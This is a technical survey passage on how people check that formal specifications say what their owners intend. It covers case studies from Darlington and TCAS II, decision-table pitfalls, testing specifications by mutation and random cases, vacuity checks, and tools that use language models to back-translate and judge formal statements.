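### Darlington: tables for the code as well

The Darlington nuclear station in Ontario was the first in Canada to implement its safety shutdown systems in software. When it was nearly ready to open in the late 1980s, the regulator had no experience judging such software and asked Parnas for advice. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes the procedure he proposed. Analysts wrote tables of the required behavior, others derived tables from the code, and an independent team compared the two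 sets. The regulator licensed the plant in 1990 but ordered a redesign because it thought the software would be too hard to change safely.

A table isn't necessarily shorter than the code. In the talk *Parnas Tables*, Kelly, a member of the verification team, gives an example with 34 executable lines of code and about 21 pages of tables. The full set filled 24 binders. Kelly says that proving the software correct cost more than $18 million and thinks it made the plant no safer, partly because the team focused on whether the code met its requirements and not on whether the requirements served their purpose. This is one participant's opinion, but according to Heitmeyer and colleagues, Parnas also complained that simple checks, which a computer could have done, took too much of the reviewers' energy and distracted them from safety.

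Nuclear engineers found the tables of 1989 close to unreadable. Wassyng and Lawford (2003), in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods in an Industrial Project*, report that small changes made a large difference during the redesign. The team turned the tables sideways so that people could read them from left to right, removed special symbols, and used English phrases whose exact meaning they defined in separate tables. One phrase concerns a setpoint, a power level at which the system shuts the reactor down:

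| ON button | OFF button | The "abnormal 1" setpoint is |
|---|---|---|
| Not pressed | Not pressed | Unchanged |
| Not pressed | Pressed | Cancelled |
| Pressed | Not pressed | Requested |
| Pressed | Pressed | Requested |

A reader can easily miss that the sentence "The ON button requests the setpoint and the OFF button cancels it" doesn't cover an operator who presses both buttons. The table requires its author to specify what happens in that case, and a nuclear engineer can judge that choice without knowing formal logic.

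Exact tables didn't prevent every misunderstanding. The Darlington requirements gave time limits for responding to inputs but didn't make clear how these applied to certain internal values that depended on earlier results. One group concluded there was no limit, while another argued that the limit for the inputs still applied. The resulting design was not what the verifiers expected, and each group cited the precision of the mathematics to support its reading.

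The regulators reviewed only a sample of the redesigned software, which they chose after the developers had finished and went through with them. Sampling is a good test of how carefully people worked, but it is unlikely to catch a rare fault. One of the two shutdown systems had 280 small programs. If three of them had faulty tables, a random sample of 28 would have only about a 27 percent chance of including at least one of the three.

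### TCAS II: aviation experts reject the formulas

The TCAS II system warns airline pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. In 1990 a committee from industry and government began writing its requirements in English, while Nancy Leveson's group at the University of California, Irvine, tried a formal specification as an experiment. The committee eventually abandoned its English version and adopted the formal one.

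In *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (1992), Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues explain that they first wrote the conditions in predicate logic. Their reviewers, who included pilots, airline representatives and manufacturers, found this unnatural and asked for something else. Replacing parts of the formulas with English phrases hardly helped, much as indented English had not helped in the flag game. The group then devised AND/OR tables, in which each row is a condition and each column is a combination of truth values. The table is true if at least one column matches.

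Leveson and colleagues, who designed the notation, report that aviation experts quickly found errors in the specification after a ten-minute tutorial. The symbol for "doesn't matter" also helped the experts notice omissions, because they had to ask whether a condition really didn't matter. Leveson and colleagues give no count of these errors and had no comparison group, so the evidence is their own account. However, their reviewers knew the system's purpose, unlike the students in most of the experiments on readers.

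AND/OR tables have a cost that formulas avoid. One of the TCAS conditions has roughly this form, along with one condition that must always hold:

(*p* ∨ *q*) ∧ (*r* ∨ *s* ∨ *t*)

A table needs a column for each way of satisfying both brackets, which makes 2 × 3 = 6 columns. Two more brackets of the same sizes would raise that to 36. Leveson's group kept tables small by naming some conditions and defining them elsewhere, but a reader then has to look up those definitions, as with the definitions beneath a Lean theorem. The full specification is about 400 pages long, according to the slides *TCAS specification*.

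Experts missed errors in the TCAS II requirements, as they had with the A-7. Heitmeyer and colleagues report that a tool checked large parts of the requirements for gaps and conflicts and found errors that an extensive manual review had not. In *Designing a Requirements Specification Language*, Leveson (1998) recalled that the group was "only half-satisfied" with the notation.

### Preferences and performance

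Leveson later helped test how readable AND/OR tables are. In *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages* (2002), Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson gave 12 graduate students in computer science and aeronautics the rules for an aircraft's speed mode in four formats: English, logical formulas, diagrams of logic gates and AND/OR tables. Nine students ranked the tables most readable, and seven ranked the formulas last.

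The students' answers don't show a similar advantage, since they did well with all four formats. Their mistakes followed no clear pattern, except that four students failed to edit the formulas correctly, mostly because of mismatched brackets. In another part of the experiment, all 12 preferred a specification that grouped small states into larger ones, but half misread it without realizing, making mistakes they had not made with the ungrouped version. Eleven found a specification with named conditions easier to edit, but 11 chose the one with every condition written out when they could pick a version for answering questions. Features that make a specification easier to write may therefore make it harder to audit.

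The questions tested whether students could find, interpret and change parts of the specification, not whether they could tell if it was right. As written, the speed-mode rules conflict because two of them can apply at once. The mode is "Default" whenever the flight-management system is in "Lateral Only" mode, and "Max Climb" whenever someone requests that. Something outside the rules may prevent this overlap, but a check for overlapping rules would have reported it. Zimmerman and colleagues don't mention the conflict, and they describe the study as preliminary.

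For diagrams there is a larger experiment, by Razali, Snook and colleagues (2007), in *Experimental Comparison of the Comprehensibility of a UML-based Formal Specification*. They compared B, a text notation based on set theory, with UML-B, which combines B with diagrams of objects and states. Forty-one students answered five questions about a small system in one notation and five about another system in the other, and about half of them started with each notation. The average scores, in marks per minute, were:

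| Task | Diagrams and text | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Changing the specification | 0.98 | 0.68 |

Both differences were statistically significant, although the students had been taught B for about nine hours and UML-B for only one. The paper's conclusion that UML-B could be up to 16 percent easier overall and 50 percent easier for changes is based on a misreading of its statistics, because those numbers are upper limits in hundredths of a mark per minute, not percentages. The averages in the table differ by about 14 percent overall and 44 percent for changes.

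Of the 34 students who gave a preference, 15 chose the text, 10 chose the diagrams and 9 chose both. The students were slower with the text even though more of them preferred it, which is a good reason not to rely on Zimmerman's rankings. But marks per minute combine speed with accuracy, so the result doesn't show that diagrams help an auditor miss fewer faults. In other comparisons, the decision trees in Siu's flag game did no better than formulas, and *Comparing Comprehensibility of Modelling Languages for Specifying Behavioural Requirements* (2015) found no significant difference between two kinds of diagram among 22 students.

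### Decision tables in business

Businesses use similar tables for prices, eligibility and approvals. As early as 1968, a program called DETRAN checked decision tables for gaps and overlaps and translated them into Fortran or Cobol. A current standard, Decision Model and Notation, lets business staff write rules as rows of a table that software can run directly. The table is then both the specification and the program, so an auditor who reads it is reading the output itself, as with Catala.

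The standard lets a table's author decide what happens when rows overlap. Suppose a shop gives pensioners a 10 percent discount and students 20 percent. Under the "unique" policy, a retired student causes an error because two rows apply. Under the "first" policy, the higher row applies, so reordering the rows changes this customer's discount, and an auditor has to check the order as well as each row. It is also easy to leave gaps at boundaries. For example, rows for customers "under 65" and "over 65" leave out anyone who is exactly 65.

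### What a single table can't show

Each new true-or-false condition doubles the number of combinations, so ten conditions give 1,024. Dashes keep the table short, but the reader has to work out which combinations each dash covers. Large systems also need many tables. Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues (2005) describe a specification with more than 1,000 tables for the C-130J transport aircraft.

A condition table also describes only the present moment. If the reactor should shut down only after the pressure has been high for two seconds, someone has to define "held for two seconds" elsewhere, as the Darlington engineers did. If the reactor must stay shut down until an operator resets it, the table needs a condition for whether it has already shut down. Wassyng and Lawford say timing was probably the most challenging issue of the project.

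Even tables that are right one by one can combine to do something unexpected. Heitmeyer and colleagues use the example of a simplified system that injects coolant into a reactor when the water pressure is too low, unless an operator has overridden it. Their tables allow the following sequence:

1. The pressure is in the middle range, and the operator turns on the "Block" switch. This starts the override.
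2. The pressure falls until it is too low. The override continues, because only the "Reset" switch or a rise into the high range ends it.
3. The system injects no coolant.

This may be intended, since operators might lower the pressure deliberately. But an owner who assumes that an override applies only to an emergency already under way could read all three tables without noticing the problem. The coverage and disjointness checks wouldn't reveal it either, because each table passes them.

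To find such sequences, software has to explore how the tables interact. Leveson's group estimated that the TCAS system has at least 10⁴⁰ states, too many to examine one by one. *Model Checking Large Software Specifications* (Chan, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) analyzes part of the system's specification with a symbolic model checker, which represents huge sets of states as formulas and searches them together. *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues, 1998) checks SCR tables against a separate list of properties that the system should have. For the reactor, one property might be that coolant flows whenever the pressure is too low, unless the operator has blocked it since the pressure fell. The method doesn't require advanced mathematical training, but somebody still has to think of each property.

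## Testing a specification with examples and mutations

An owner may recognize a bad result even if they would never have thought of the property missing from the specification. Several tools therefore work out what a specification allows in a particular case and let a person decide whether that is acceptable, without having to read the formula.

Lahiri points out that a request to "remove duplicates" from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] has two meanings. The program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. A formula for either meaning looks sensible, so an auditor could easily approve the wrong one. Someone who sees both lists knows immediately which one they meant.

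### Accepting good outputs and rejecting altered ones

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, defined two measures based on this idea. They require only a set of tests, each with an input *i* and a correct output *o*:

- Correctness: the specification accepts every pair (*i*, *o*).
- Completeness: software alters each correct output in a few ways to get wrong pairs (*i*, *o′*). The score is the share of these that the specification rejects.

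A specification that accepts everything is correct by this definition, but its completeness is 0.

Lahiri applied the measures to a collection of specifications, mostly written by language models, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. The researchers who assembled the collection had rated each specification as wrong, weak or strong. One of the tasks is to find the elements that two arrays have in common. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], a correct result is [4, 5]. The specification has two clauses:

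1. For every *x*: *x* ∈ *result* → (*x* ∈ *a* ∧ *x* ∈ *b*)
2. No element occurs twice in *result*.

The researchers rated this specification strong. It correctly accepts [4, 5] and rejects [6], because 6 is not in the second array. But it also accepts [4], [5] and the empty list, because it requires everything in the result to be in both arrays without requiring the result to include every common element. Replacing the one-way arrow with a two-way arrow (↔) adds that requirement. The assertion about common items in Kaufman's experiment had the same weakness.

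Lahiri's tool altered each correct output in up to five ways, by dropping an element or inserting a random number. It can make only two shorter lists from [4, 5]. The specification accepts both but rejects every longer list, because the inserted number is either a repeat or not in both arrays. Three rejections out of five match the score of 0.6 that Lahiri reports. If the arrays had five elements in common, all five altered lists could have been shorter, and the same specification could have scored 0. The score can therefore reveal a gap in the specification but doesn't measure how serious it is.

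The tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications. Its scores mostly agreed with the human ratings, but at least three specifications rated strong had gaps. One was for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, and it required only that no difference exceed the result. For [1, 2, 5], where the right answer is 4, it would accept 1,000.

Three other specifications failed the correctness check because somebody had copied a test incorrectly, for instance by entering 25 as the cube of 5. People can get a single case wrong too, though such a mistake is easy to confirm and correct.

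### Random tests of Lean specifications

Lahiri's tool uses Dafny's prover to check whether a specification accepts a given output. Feng and Sergey estimate that a budget for dozens of these checks in Dafny would barely cover three or four in Lean (*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a 2026 post on the blog *Proofs and Intuitions*).

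They use *property-based testing* instead, in which software generates many random cases and looks for one that violates a stated property. A single counterexample exposes an error without any proof. For each test, they check that:

1. the specification covers the input;
2. it accepts the intended output;
3. it rejects every other output.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes LeetProof, a system that turns an English request into a verified program and includes the same checks.

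One of Feng and Sergey's examples is a sorting specification that requires the result to be in order and to contain every element of the input. For the empty list, the random generator soon produces [0], and the specification accepts it, so a program could satisfy the specification and still add numbers that were never in the input. The formula they print also skips the first element of the input, because it has 0 < *i* where it needs 0 ≤ *i*, so it would accept [1, 2] as the sorted version of [3, 1, 2]. Their English description doesn't mention this, so a reader who relied on it would miss the error. Their third check would find the error by dropping the 3 from [1, 2, 3].

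They ran the checks on VERINA and CLEVER, two leading benchmarks for verified Lean programs, whose creators had already vetted the specifications. The checks exposed gaps in 13 of 188 VERINA specifications and 18 of 104 CLEVER specifications, about 10 percent overall. Both teams acknowledged the errors. In the invented comparison of two audits, 10 percent of specifications also still had a gap after human review, so that figure was not too pessimistic.

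One VERINA task is to find the last position of a number in a sorted array, or return −1 if the number isn't there. The specification has one condition for results of 0 or more and another for −1. It has none for −2, so a program that always returns −2 satisfies it.

One CLEVER task is to write a number in binary with "db" at each end, so that 32 becomes "db100000db". The specification turns each character between the ends into a digit by subtracting the character code of "0". In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below 0, so the character "/", whose code is one lower, also counts as 0. The specification therefore accepts "db/db" for the input 0. The software found this error by slightly altering the correct output. Random testing would probably have missed it, because random strings would almost never begin and end with "db".

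A larger gap in the same formula is that it doesn't require each digit to be 0 or 1. The character code of "P" is 32 higher than that of "0", so the formula accepts "dbPdb" as an answer for 32. Changing one character of "db100000db" would never produce that string.

Ten percent is probably too low for another reason. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had AI agents audit all 161 CLEVER entries and found arguably erroneous specifications in 80 of them. That is about half of the collection, while random testing found a gap in only 17 percent of CLEVER specifications, though the 80 include errors other than underspecification.

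### Altering the specification

If a verified program already exists, software can alter the specification or the program as well as the output:

| What the software alters | Sign of a possible gap |
|---|---|
| The correct output | The specification accepts the altered output |
| The specification | The program still satisfies a stricter version |
| The program | The altered program still satisfies the specification |

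Programmers call such alterations *mutations*. The reasoning behind the second row is that a proof shows that the specification allows everything the program does. If the program also satisfies a stricter version, the original allows some behavior that the program never shows, and a person can judge whether that behavior would be acceptable. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*, automated this method for Dafny:

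1. Software copies the specification many times and makes one small change in each copy, such as replacing ≤ with <.
2. It discards any copy that is equivalent to the original or weaker, because the program is bound to satisfy it.
3. It discards any copy that has become vacuous.
4. It reruns the whole proof with each remaining copy and reports the strictest ones that pass.

The program that always returns the empty list satisfies the one-clause sorting specification. Replacing ≤ with < in the specification leaves the proof valid, so its owner has to ask why this program never returns two equal numbers.

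When the tool tested the same specification with a correct sorting program, none of the 50 altered copies survived, so it gave no warning. Goldweber and colleagues attribute this to extra proof hints in the program's loops. In any case, replacing an operator can't add the missing clause about permutations.

A much simpler check in IronSpec would catch this specification. It needs no prover and examines only which inputs and outputs the clauses mention. It gives the one-clause specification a severe warning because the clause never mentions the input.

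Testers can also write cases by hand, for example that the specification must reject [42, 500] as the sorted version of [42, 1, 500]. If the prover can't confirm this, the tester asks it to prove that the specification accepts [42, 500]. A successful proof shows that the specification has a gap. If both attempts fail, the prover probably needs more help.

With these methods, Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification errors in six verified systems, all of which the developers confirmed. The simple check exposed five, handwritten cases three, and altered specifications two. For example, the specification of an Amazon encryption library would have allowed an encryption routine that returns a single zero byte for every message.

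The three errors found with handwritten cases were in the specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets computers on a blockchain network agree even if some of them are malicious. The specification includes a description of what an attacker can do. One error prevented attackers from copying certain signed data out of some messages, although a real attacker could. The other two allowed false messages that appeared to carry honest computers' signatures. The proof passed because the errors compensated for one another. When the testers corrected only the first error, the proof failed.

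These methods still take human time. Of the 61 altered specifications that survived across all the experiments, 13 pointed to gaps that the developers had left on purpose. Investigating a survivor took tens of minutes to several hours, mostly because the testers first had to understand the system. But knowing what had been altered narrowed their search, in one case to a single clause of a 22-line condition.

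### Altering the program

When Fonseca and colleagues disabled IronFleet's protection against duplicates, the program still passed verification. *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (Ji, 2023) presents a tool that makes such changes automatically. A changed program may pass because the specification deliberately leaves something open, so the tool also runs the project's ordinary tests. If the changed program passes verification but fails a test, the test covers a requirement that the specification lacks.

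One of Ji's two case studies was Diem, a payment network developed at Meta. Each Diem account has a sequence number that goes up by 1 after every transaction, so that an attacker can't submit an old transaction again. One mutation made the program add 0 instead. The proof still passed, but a test failed.

In Diem, 16 changed programs passed verification. Ji confirmed that 13 of them revealed real omissions in the specification, which the developers corrected. One behaved exactly like the original program. The other two passed because of a deliberate gap. The specification required the product of two parameters to be 0, so either one could change from 0 to 1 as long as the other stayed at 0.

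The other case study was s2n, Amazon's software for encrypting internet connections. It has 6,772 places where the tool can make a change, too many to try in every combination, so the tool built on changes that seemed closer to passing the proof. After 72 hours it had found 348 changed programs that passed. Ji examined 22 of these, giving priority to those that failed a test, and confirmed 21 blind spots. One change would make the program crash if it reached a particular line, but the changed program passed verification and the tests. Ji didn't choose the 22 at random, so we can't infer from them how many of the other 326 point to real omissions.

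The tests help only if someone wrote them independently of the specification. Otherwise, both may have the same gap.

### Rules that hold for a trivial reason

Software can also detect specifications that are vacuous, like the photo check in Chapar. Consider a rule that a circuit must eventually answer every request:

G(*request* → F *answer*)

If a mistake in the model of the circuit prevents any request from arriving, the rule holds whatever the circuit does. To detect this, software replaces "F *answer*" with "false" and checks again. The altered rule holds only if there is never a request. If the circuit satisfies the altered rule too, it satisfies the original only vacuously. The principle is the same as in IronSpec, since the altered rule is stricter than the original.

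Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David and colleagues at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported in the 1990s that about 20 percent of properties typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always indicated a real problem in the design, the property or the model of the circuit's surroundings. Goldweber and colleagues mention a smart contract, already in use, that would let someone spend the same money twice. Notional Finance discovered the flaw in 2022. The proof had passed despite the flaw because part of the contract's specification was vacuous.

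*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes how to recognize specifications that are vacuous for every possible design. Software can alter such a specification into a simpler one with exactly the same meaning. For example, "the aircraft is always level and eventually level" means only that it is always level. The redundant half does no harm, but its author may have meant something else by it.

A vacuity check wouldn't catch the missing clause in the one-clause sorting specification if the program really sorts, because the clause about order does constrain that program.

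### Asking about the cases where programs disagree

TiCoder uses test cases to find out what a user wants before a formal specification exists. A language model writes several candidate programs for a request, along with possible tests. TiCoder prioritizes tests on which the candidates disagree and asks the user whether the expected output is right, to which the user can answer "yes", "no" or "undefined". It then runs the candidates and eliminates those that conflict with the answer.

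For the task of finding common elements, a tool might ask the user whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers "no", the tool eliminates the candidate programs that keep repeats. The user has supplied the second clause of the Dafny specification without seeing a formula. If each question divided the remaining candidates evenly, five answers would reduce 32 candidates to one.

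*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Naik and colleagues, 2022) evaluated the tool on two collections of Python exercises. The first question contained a test that matched the intended behavior for 61 percent of the exercises in one collection and 73 percent in the other. Within ten questions, these figures rose to 87 and 96 percent.

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes the study, in which 15 developers had up to 15 minutes for each of three tasks and used either an ordinary AI assistant or one of two versions of TiCoder. They judged the AI-written code correctly 40 percent of the time with the ordinary assistant and 84 percent with TiCoder. Lahiri reports in a later article that TiCoder also reduced their mental workload significantly.

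This is a large gain, but the study was small and the tasks were short. TiCoder also ranks the programs by how many approved tests they pass, so the developers may have had better code to judge. Because they were judging programs, the study is only indirect evidence about auditing specifications.

### Why a case is easier to judge than a rule

In the flag game, anyone who sees a robot go to the flag and stay there can tell that it loses. The hard part is thinking of that plan, which software can do. Software also applies the formula exactly, even if the owner would misread an "or" or overlook a one-way arrow.

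Drawing example plans hardly helped the readers in Hurley and colleagues' experiment, but the readers had to come up with the plans themselves. A tool for auditors would instead search for plans that satisfy the specification in unexpected ways.

Cases help less when they are hard to judge. Most people can check whether a list of three numbers is in order, but few can tell whether a housing benefit of €412.60 is right for a family with two part-time incomes. An owner who tries to work it out may need the same rules that are in the specification. A case about interest rates is just as hard to judge for someone who doesn't know the convention for interpolating them. Cases for QBFT were useful only once the people testing it understood what an attacker could do.

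### Gaps that testing leaves

Altered outputs can expose only the kinds of mistakes someone thought to include. If the software that alters them drops and inserts items, it will expose a sorting specification that lets a program lose customer records, but unless it also reorders items, it won't reveal that the specification lets customers with the same surname change places. A tester would have had to think of delivering the same request twice to expose the missing clause in IronFleet. TiCoder has a similar weakness. If all the candidate programs make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so the user gets no question about it.

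Tests can also raise false alarms when a task has several right answers. Both [4, 5] and [5, 4] are correct lists of common elements. A test that expects the specification to reject every output but one would wrongly report a gap. Lahiri's completeness score avoids this by not requiring a single correct output. Feng and Sergey suggest letting users define which outputs count as equivalent, but then someone has to check that definition too.

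Many specifications are also difficult to run. To confirm from the definition that 97 is prime, Dafny's prover has to check every smaller number that might divide it. Software can do this because the range is finite, and Feng and Sergey look for such ranges automatically. But no finite search can disprove the statement "there is a number with this property" if the number could be arbitrarily large. Testing is therefore of little use for many statements in pure mathematics, where attempted proofs serve a similar purpose.

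A test can't reveal a wish that nobody has expressed and that the examples don't bring to mind. The two-clause sorting specification passes every check on its outputs, but it allows a program that takes 77 years to sort 20 numbers. An owner who looks at examples of the outputs it allows will approve them all, because each one is a correctly sorted list.

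## Using AI to translate, explain and judge specifications

Examples show what a specification accepts in particular cases. To find out what it requires in general, an owner has to read it or have a language model explain it in English. Several tools now use a model this way. But a model can misread a formula too, and fluent English makes the mistake harder to notice.

### Translating the formula back into English

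*Back-translation* means turning a formal statement back into ordinary language so that someone can compare it with the original request. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. A model translates the owner's request into a formal specification (*autoformalization*).
2. A second model, which sees the specification but not the request, describes in English what the specification requires.
3. A person or a third model compares this description with the request.

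The second model must not see the request, because a model that has just read "sort the list" tends to interpret the formula as a description of sorting even when it isn't one.

Suppose the first model writes the sorting clause about order but omits the one about keeping the same items. A careful back-translation would read: "The result is a list in ascending order. It need not contain the same items as the input." Anyone who compares this with the request will notice the missing clause. A less careful back-translation would read: "The routine returns the list in ascending order." Here "the list" suggests the same items, so the translation matches the request even though the specification does not.

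*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a stricter comparison, which checks that every clause in each text has a counterpart in the other. It wouldn't help with the second version, because the error is no longer in the text.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, give an example in which even a literal back-translation could hide the error. A textbook exercise states that a nonempty set *G* of real *n* × *n* matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. An AI agent's Lean version has these conditions and this conclusion:

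- If *A* ∈ *G* and *B* ∈ *G*, then *AB* ∈ *G*.
- If *A* ∈ *G*, then *A*⁻¹ ∈ *G*.
- Therefore 1 ∈ *G*.

The Lean statement is false because it drops the textbook's unstated assumption that the matrices are invertible. In Mathlib every square matrix has an "inverse", which is the zero matrix if the matrix isn't invertible. The set containing only the zero matrix is therefore closed under products and inverses, but it doesn't contain the identity. The obvious back-translation, "a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity", doesn't reveal the error, because it matches the textbook almost word for word. Two AI judges that compared the Lean with the textbook directly gave the Lean statement 6 and 10 out of 10, and three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

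*Symbolic Informalization* (2026) recommends translating formulas into English by fixed rules, because models can hallucinate. Such rules would never turn "a list" into "the list", but they would probably still render *A*⁻¹ as "the inverse of *A*" unless one of them spelled out Mathlib's convention.

### claimcheck

claimcheck is an open tool that carries out the second and third steps. Fernanda Graciolli, in *New open tool*, announced it in February 2026 for the company Midspiral, as a way to narrow the gap between the guarantee a proof gives and the one its owner wanted. The user supplies pairs, each with a requirement in English and the formal statement that is supposed to cover it. For each pair, the tool answers "confirmed" or "disputed".

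In one run, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array *a* and return the rest as *c*. The formal version was:

a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]

In Dafny, such a range leaves out its upper end, so this formula keeps every element except the last. The first model, which hadn't seen the requirement, described it that way, and the second model disputed the pair because the formula left out the wrong element.

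Socket's *claimcheck* page reports an early test on 36 pairs, eight of them deliberately wrong. The tool was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for a single model call that did both steps in order. Because the test was small and the single call was run only once, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, built a much larger test with 3,234 pairs in four languages for formal proofs (Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq).

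Researchers usually create faulty pairs by editing correct ones, so a judge can do well just by noticing which statements look edited. Amster and colleagues countered this by including 1,029 harmless edits, such as adding a double negation, which a good judge should accept. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the back-translations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared them with the requirements. The scores below are the average of two percentages, the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of faulty pairs rejected:

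| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call that sees requirement and formula | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless edits and typical faults | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Back-translation, then comparison | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

For Lean, back-translation had the higher average score but missed more of the faulty statements, 11.6 percent compared with 4.1 percent for the single call with the list. It scored higher because it rejected far fewer faithful statements. If 100 of 1,000 Lean statements were faulty, back-translation would miss 12 of them and raise about 113 false alarms, while the single call would miss 4 and raise about 266. An owner with enough time to check the alarms would be better off with the single call.

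The experiments support hiding the requirement from the first model. When that model could see it, the share of faulty pairs the tool caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. The case for back-translation is weaker because its benefit depends on the judge. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained up to 27 points from a version of the method in which the judge also sees the formula. Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored between 91 and 95 in a single call, and when given the same list, it did about as well without back-translation as with it. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, with DeepSeek-V3, in which direct judging clearly did better.

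The tool would probably score lower on real mistakes, because most of the faulty statements in Isabelle and Rocq just negate the correct one, which is hard to overlook. The tool also relies on the user to list the requirements. If nobody wrote down that a server must ignore duplicate requests, the tool has no pair to check for that requirement.

### How often AI judges are wrong

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade Lean translations of university textbook statements. A translation passed if Lean accepted it as well-formed and both models gave it at least 9 out of 10. This verdict matched the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations by the AI system Aristotle. Of the 46 translations that passed, the reviewers considered 44 faithful.

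Aristotle made too few mistakes for this result to establish the judges' miss rate, meaning the share of unfaithful translations they accept. Only six of its well-formed translations were unfaithful. The judges passed two of those, though one is debatable because one of the three reviewers also accepted it. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) reports a similar audit, in which an expert gave substantially lower scores to only 3 of 138 translations that both judges had accepted. That audit doesn't give a miss rate either, because it covered only accepted translations, and the expert could see the judges' scores.

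*ShadowBench* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a panel of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 could identify faithful translations. Each model voted three times, and the majority decided. On ProofNet, a set of short undergraduate statements, 87 percent of the translations the panel accepted were faithful. But 80 percent of all the well-formed translations were faithful, so accepting all of them would have agreed with the experts just as often as the panel did. On ShadowBench's own statements, which are longer and at postgraduate or research level, the panel accepted few translations, and fewer than a quarter of those were faithful.

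The published figures allow a rough comparison of the errors that matter to an auditor:

| Statements | Judges | Faulty ones accepted | Faithful ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 6 | 3 of 47 |
| ProofNet (Han and colleagues) | Panel of three models | 56% | 11% |
| ShadowBench (Han and colleagues) | The same panel | 7% | 91% |
| Edited competition problems in Lean (Amster and colleagues) | claimcheck | 12% | 13% |

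The 7 percent is unimpressive because the panel rejected nearly everything. Han and colleagues' own method agreed with the experts 98.8 percent of the time. It checks in Lean whether a translation is equivalent to a set of simpler theorems that together express the intended one. Someone first has to write a trusted formal version of the theorem, so the method can grade translators but can't audit a new specification.

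*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) found that an AI judge missed 26 percent of the faulty software specifications that tests had exposed, so an AI judge can't replace the tests.

Human reviewers don't always agree with each other. Pairs of Zhang's reviewers agreed on 76 to 91 percent of the Aristotle translations. By contrast, the two experts in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) initially disagreed on 3 of 599 temporal-logic translations. The AI judges in that study varied in how closely their verdicts matched the experts'.

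Newer models are much better translators. GPT-5.2, judging alone, accepted Lean translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 for 83 percent of the textbook statements each, compared with 21 percent when GPT-5.2 wrote the translations itself in one attempt. It rejected 54 of the newer models' well-formed translations, but a second review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found translation errors in only four of them. Opus was partly reviewing its own work, but GPT-5.2 certainly made some mistakes, because in nine cases it gave different grades to two translations that Lean could prove equivalent.

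A judge's alarms become less useful as translators improve. Let *e* be the share of translations that are unfaithful, *m* the share of those that the judge misses, and *f* the share of faithful ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is then:

*e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*)

Suppose a check misses 10 percent of wrong translations (*m*) and rejects 10 percent of correct ones (*f*). If 30 percent of all translations are wrong, 79 percent of the rejections are real errors, but if only 1 percent are wrong, that share falls to 8 percent. People may stop reading rejections carefully when about eleven out of twelve are false alarms.

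Some evidence suggests that newer models are also better judges. Zhang and colleagues had Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge 69 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected and people had labeled. The two models found 47 of the 57 that the human majority considered unfaithful. They also flagged four of the 12 that the majority considered faithful, and Lean confirmed that two of those four were wrong. Opus could run Lean to check definitions, which probably helps with conventions such as the inverse of a singular matrix. But the sample leaves out every translation GPT-5.2 had accepted, so it doesn't show how many of GPT-5.2's misses the newer models would catch.

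### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a formal version of a company's rules. AWS demonstrates it with a policy for approving mortgages. It works as follows:

1. The owner uploads the policy document.
2. The service extracts variables, such as income, and formal rules about them.
3. It produces a report that scores how accurately the rules represent the document and how much of it they cover, with links from each rule to the statements it came from.
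4. The owner reviews the rules and tests them.
5. When the chatbot answers a customer, models translate the answer into logic, and the service checks it against the rules.

Suppose the document requires a deposit of 20 percent, and a later sentence lowers this to 10 percent for first-time buyers. If the service extracts only the first rule, the later sentence will have no rule linked to it, and the coverage score should fall. The owner can then look for the gap without reading any logic. As with Catala, a person can compare one passage with one rule. But if the document never mentions self-employed applicants, the rules can match it perfectly and still give the chatbot no guidance about them.

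In *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025), AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". That figure is about the chatbot's answers. It doesn't measure how often the extracted rules are wrong, or how often owners notice. In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), AWS acknowledges that the results depend on how well the policy is defined.

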